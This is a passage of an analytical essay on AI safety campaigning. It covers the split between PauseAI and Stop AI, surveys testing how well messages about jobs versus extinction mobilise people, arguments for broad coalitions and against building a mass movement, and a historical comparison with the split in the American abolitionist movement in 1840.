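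Campaigners benefit from having sympathisers inside AI companies. Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at Anthropic, and OpenAI's employees helped talk Greg Brockman out of his second gift to Leading the Future. But very few employees resign in public, and those who own shares in a company worth $1.7 trillion have a financial reason to think well of it. The case for working at an AI company is stronger for a researcher who would test its models for dangerous behaviour than for one who would make them more useful to customers, though recruiters may understate how much the two jobs overlap.

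### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI split from some of its fellow protesters in 2024 because those protesters wanted to break the law. They founded Stop AI to block company doors. One of the founders, Guido Reichstadter, later held the 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic.

PauseAI's rule against illegal protest protects its members as much as its image. A nurse or a foreign student can join a march without worrying that the organisers will ask her to risk her licence or visa by blocking a doorway. Volunteers who meet politicians can also promise that their group obeys the law. Stop AI's members think that lawful protest is too easy to ignore and that getting arrested shows they mean what they say. They also wanted a trial, because a jury would then have to hear about the danger. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage during a talk in San Francisco and handed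 Sam Altman a subpoena.

Separate organisations suit these two strategies better than a single one, and the Austrian experiment on distancing suggests that the lawful group gains by making the difference clear. But the separation protects PauseAI only if people notice it, and commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist on the basis of 34 chat messages. A split can also make the more radical group harder to restrain, since the cautious members who might have talked somebody out of a bad idea now belong to another organisation.

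### Extinction risk against present harms

Other critics of AI think talk of extinction is part of the problem. In a published reply to the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Some critics add that warnings about an all-powerful machine are good advertising for the companies that sell it.

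Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, in experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read such stories became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that these stories distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who may have time for only one AI bill a year, and donors, who have to divide limited money between causes.

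People focused on extinction and people focused on present harms disagree partly about facts, so politeness won't end the dispute. In a 2026 discussion of AI campaigning, one reader said they would not join a movement solely about extinction because they thought the arguments about extinction were wrong, but would join one about the harms already visible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% will find it strange to spend time on biased hiring software. These two people can still work together on a law that both want for different reasons.

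### What message tests found

Campaigners who want such alliances often cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and participants picked those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give everything a high score.

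Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The messages about children performed most consistently, while older people responded most strongly to both leading themes. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

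The survey is more reliable about the 18 messages than about the six themes. The 15 questions produced nearly 16,000 sets of choices, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. But each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could sharply lower its average. A line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme. Without that line, participants chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

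Ranking messages also doesn't show whether any of them would move people to act. Even the last-place message might produce thousands of signatures, or the winner might produce few. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which is a poor basis for a political campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have no personal experience of the danger. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI.

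Social Change Lab's British experiment in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, and more than a quarter of them later signed a real petition. On an index that set the most mobilising harm at 100, environmental damage came first, jobs scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, so campaigners should be wary of assuming the rest of the ranking holds in another country. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal, included plans for an American experiment as well as the British one, which would help show whether it does.

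Neither study shows that campaigners should leave extinction out. The most persuasive sequence in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) began with jobs, data centres and children, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, people using AI to cause catastrophes, and AI itself as a threat. It finished with proposals for tests, incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls. According to the firm, this worked with men and women on the left and the right. The break-in may have made those last two threats easier to believe than they were in October 2025.

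People who already want a pause also take loss of control fairly seriously. JUST Capital asked them what they would most want a pause to address. Safety, including losing control of AI, came second with 20%, behind data privacy with 21%. The safety category also included AI causing harm in general, so the 20% doesn't measure how many people fear extinction.

A campaigner's 2026 essay credited the Seismic Foundation with finding that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but this claim seems to be wrong, or at least badly sourced. The foundation's announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, mentions no such fall. The survey was conducted only once, in June 2025, so a two-year trend would require someone else's earlier poll, perhaps with a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom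 work at the foundation, cited the same survey four months later when they wrote that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. YouGov found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, though other polls did show some decline in concern about AI.

### The case for a broad coalition

PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the London march of February 2026 to bring these worries together. Pull the Plug's founders were Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners didn't have to choose between the harm AI does now and less likely but very serious future scenarios.

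The organisers let the speakers disagree. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while an academic who had won a court case against Apple talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. A children's illustrator called AI a thief on a homemade flag, and many marchers brought up the water that data centres use. Afterwards people discussed their fears in small groups. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The attendees Transformer asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not been following it, so the organisers had reached people who don't closely follow AI news.

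Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety groups will never match the industry's money, so they need allies with many supporters, and that the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. He thinks Congress will pass something on AI regardless, and will listen to whichever constituencies have organised. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains the risk to ordinary people, imagines an Ohio family with a father worried about his office job, a teenager attached to a chatbot, and a data centre being built behind the school. He would talk to all of them about what they already care about.

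These allies want different things, and a company or government could satisfy most of them without making superintelligence any less likely.

| Ally's main worry | Likely demand | How it might reduce extinction risk | What might satisfy the ally instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Limits on replacing staff | Lower profits from more capable AI | Retraining or compensation |
| Children | Safety tests for chatbots | Testing rules that could extend to dangerous abilities | Age checks |
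| Data centres | Local bans | Less computing power, if enough places refuse | Cheaper electricity or another site |
| Art | Consent and payment for training data | More expensive training | Licence fees |

Trippenbach and colleagues think a law that responds to chatbot suicides could give officials powers they can later use against catastrophic risks. Such a law could require tests before release, outside audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. They also admit that it might stop at age limits. People who fear extinction therefore gain most from an alliance when they help draft the bill, because a regulator who may test chatbots only for harmful conversations can't do much about a system that hacks its way out of a laboratory.

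### Leicht's case against building a movement

Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that building a mass movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He thinks the AI policies worth supporting change too quickly for such a movement to follow. A campaign built in 2023 around stopping at GPT-4's level or a fixed amount of computing power would by now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as betrayal.

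Supporters also need to see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which helps them explain a move from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, such as when a company stops selling a powerful model but keeps using it internally. Leicht expects a movement without a measure of success to drift towards whatever excites its members, such as general hostility to technology companies.

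Leicht's most original argument is that activists have less influence when they seem insincere. Politicians don't much care about winning the votes of 5,000 activists, but may see them as a sign of what millions of others think. If it turns out that safety donors recruited and trained those activists, they are a much weaker sign, and politicians may begin to doubt spontaneous opposition too. Leicht attributes the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws to opposition that looked genuine, led by people like Bannon. He would rather fund narrow groups that speak for one constituency on one subject, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

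David Sacks did accuse donors of manufacturing the public's fear, much as Leicht had warned. Leicht's argument about changing demands is weaker. He contrasts AI safety with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which succeeded by sticking to one policy. But a worldwide halt is also one policy, and PauseAI hasn't had to change it since 2023. Data centres have also become an election issue with little help from safety groups. Leicht's essay is fairly persuasive against paying to create a movement, but it gives less reason to avoid one that already exists.

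A related worry is that more skilled politicians will take over whatever support campaigners gather. In the LessWrong discussion of PauseAI's appeal, one participant relayed a version of this worry, that companies might set up a body to approve "safe" research, persuade governments to give it legal force, and then use it to stop their competitors while continuing their own work. The usual precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain American railways but which, on a common reading, ended up shielding them from competition.

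PauseAI's organisers took the point seriously, but answered that a precise demand makes substitution easier to notice, and that trained volunteers who know one another are harder to mislead than a crowd. When a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a colleague with climate experience warned within minutes that firms could use them for greenwashing. Still, one organiser in Australia estimated that about half the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances. If a politician offered those members a data centre law, they could leave satisfied without having been deceived.

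### The abolitionists' split of 1840

American abolitionists fell out over similar questions. By 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society had about 1,350 local branches and perhaps 250,000 members. William Lloyd Garrison, editor of the Boston newspaper *The Liberator*, agreed with his rivals that slavery should end immediately. But he also attacked churches that tolerated slavery, supported an equal role for women in the society, and refused to vote because he thought every government that relied on force was sinful.

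Lewis Tappan, a New York merchant who had paid for much of the society's work, feared that all this would drive away ministers and churchgoers. Other members wanted to run candidates, which was awkward because the society's most famous figure rejected voting. In April 1840 some of them founded the Liberty Party and nominated James Birney, a former slaveholder, for president.

The society split at its meeting in New York that May. The executive committee had already handed the society's newspaper to a local group, which kept the paper out of Garrison's control, and Garrison had brought hundreds of supporters from New England by boat. Delegates voted 557 to 451 to let Abby Kelley, a Quaker lecturer, sit on a committee with men. Tappan and his allies walked out and founded a rival society.

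Garrison's wing kept the old society and became more radical. From 1844 it called for the North to leave the Union. It also sent out lecturers such as Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, and helped overturn Massachusetts's ban on interracial marriage. Tappan's wing worked through churches and supported the *National Era*, the paper that first published *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. The Liberty Party won about 7,000 votes in 1840 and about 62,000 in 1844.

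Its growth may have helped the Democrat James Polk win the presidency in 1844, the worse result for opponents of slavery. Polk wanted to annex Texas, where slavery was legal, while his Whig opponent, Henry Clay, was more hesitant. New York decided the election.

| Candidate | Votes in New York, 1844 |
|---|---|
| James Polk (Democrat) | 237,588 |
| Henry Clay (Whig) | 232,482 |
| James Birney (Liberty) | 15,812 |

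Polk won New York by 5,106 votes and the Electoral College by 170 to 105. With New York's 36 electors, Clay would have won by 141 to 134. If all of Birney's supporters in the state had voted for Polk or Clay, Clay would have needed about 66% of them to win it. If those who didn't vote for Clay had stayed at home, he would have needed about 32%.

Whigs blamed the Liberty Party for Clay's defeat, and many historians have repeated the charge, but Vernon Volpe disputed it in *The Liberty Party and Polk's Election, 1844* (1991). Clay owned slaves and had softened his opposition to annexing Texas that summer, so many Liberty voters might never have supported him. Whigs also complained of fraud in New York City. Still, most Liberty voters had probably been Whigs, and Clay needed only a third of them if the others abstained. Congress approved annexation at the end of February 1845, a few days before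 Polk took office, and Texas joined the Union as a slave state.

The abolitionists also lost money and a national organisation because of the split, though the economic depression after 1837 had already hurt both. The old society's income fell steeply. Members spent years denouncing one another, and neither successor ever rebuilt the network of branches they had shared.

The two wings did reach different people. Garrison's lecturers could attack churches and the Constitution without losing anyone an election, while the political abolitionists learned to win votes. Many of them joined the Free Soil Party, which took 10% of the vote in 1848, and later the Republicans. They won votes by asking for less than abolition. Both parties promised to keep slavery out of the western territories and not to abolish it in the South. Slavery ended only after a civil war that neither wing had planned, so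 it is hard to say how much this division of labour contributed to ending it.

The abolitionists' dispute over women taking part probably didn't require such a bitter break. The historian Aileen Kraditor argued in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969) that Garrison wanted a society open to every abolitionist, whatever else they believed. Members did not have to support women's rights, only to let women take part. Tappan could reply that his churchgoers would not accept even that. The London marchers had an easier time, since an illustrator could march beside someone who fears extinction without giving anything up. They would face the abolitionists' problem if a political party offered the illustrator the licence fees she wants in return for dropping the demand for a slowdown.

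Garrison's side kept quarrelling after its opponents left. In 1851 Douglass endorsed political action and rejected Garrison's view that the Constitution protected slavery. The two men had toured together for years, but were soon attacking each other in their newspapers.
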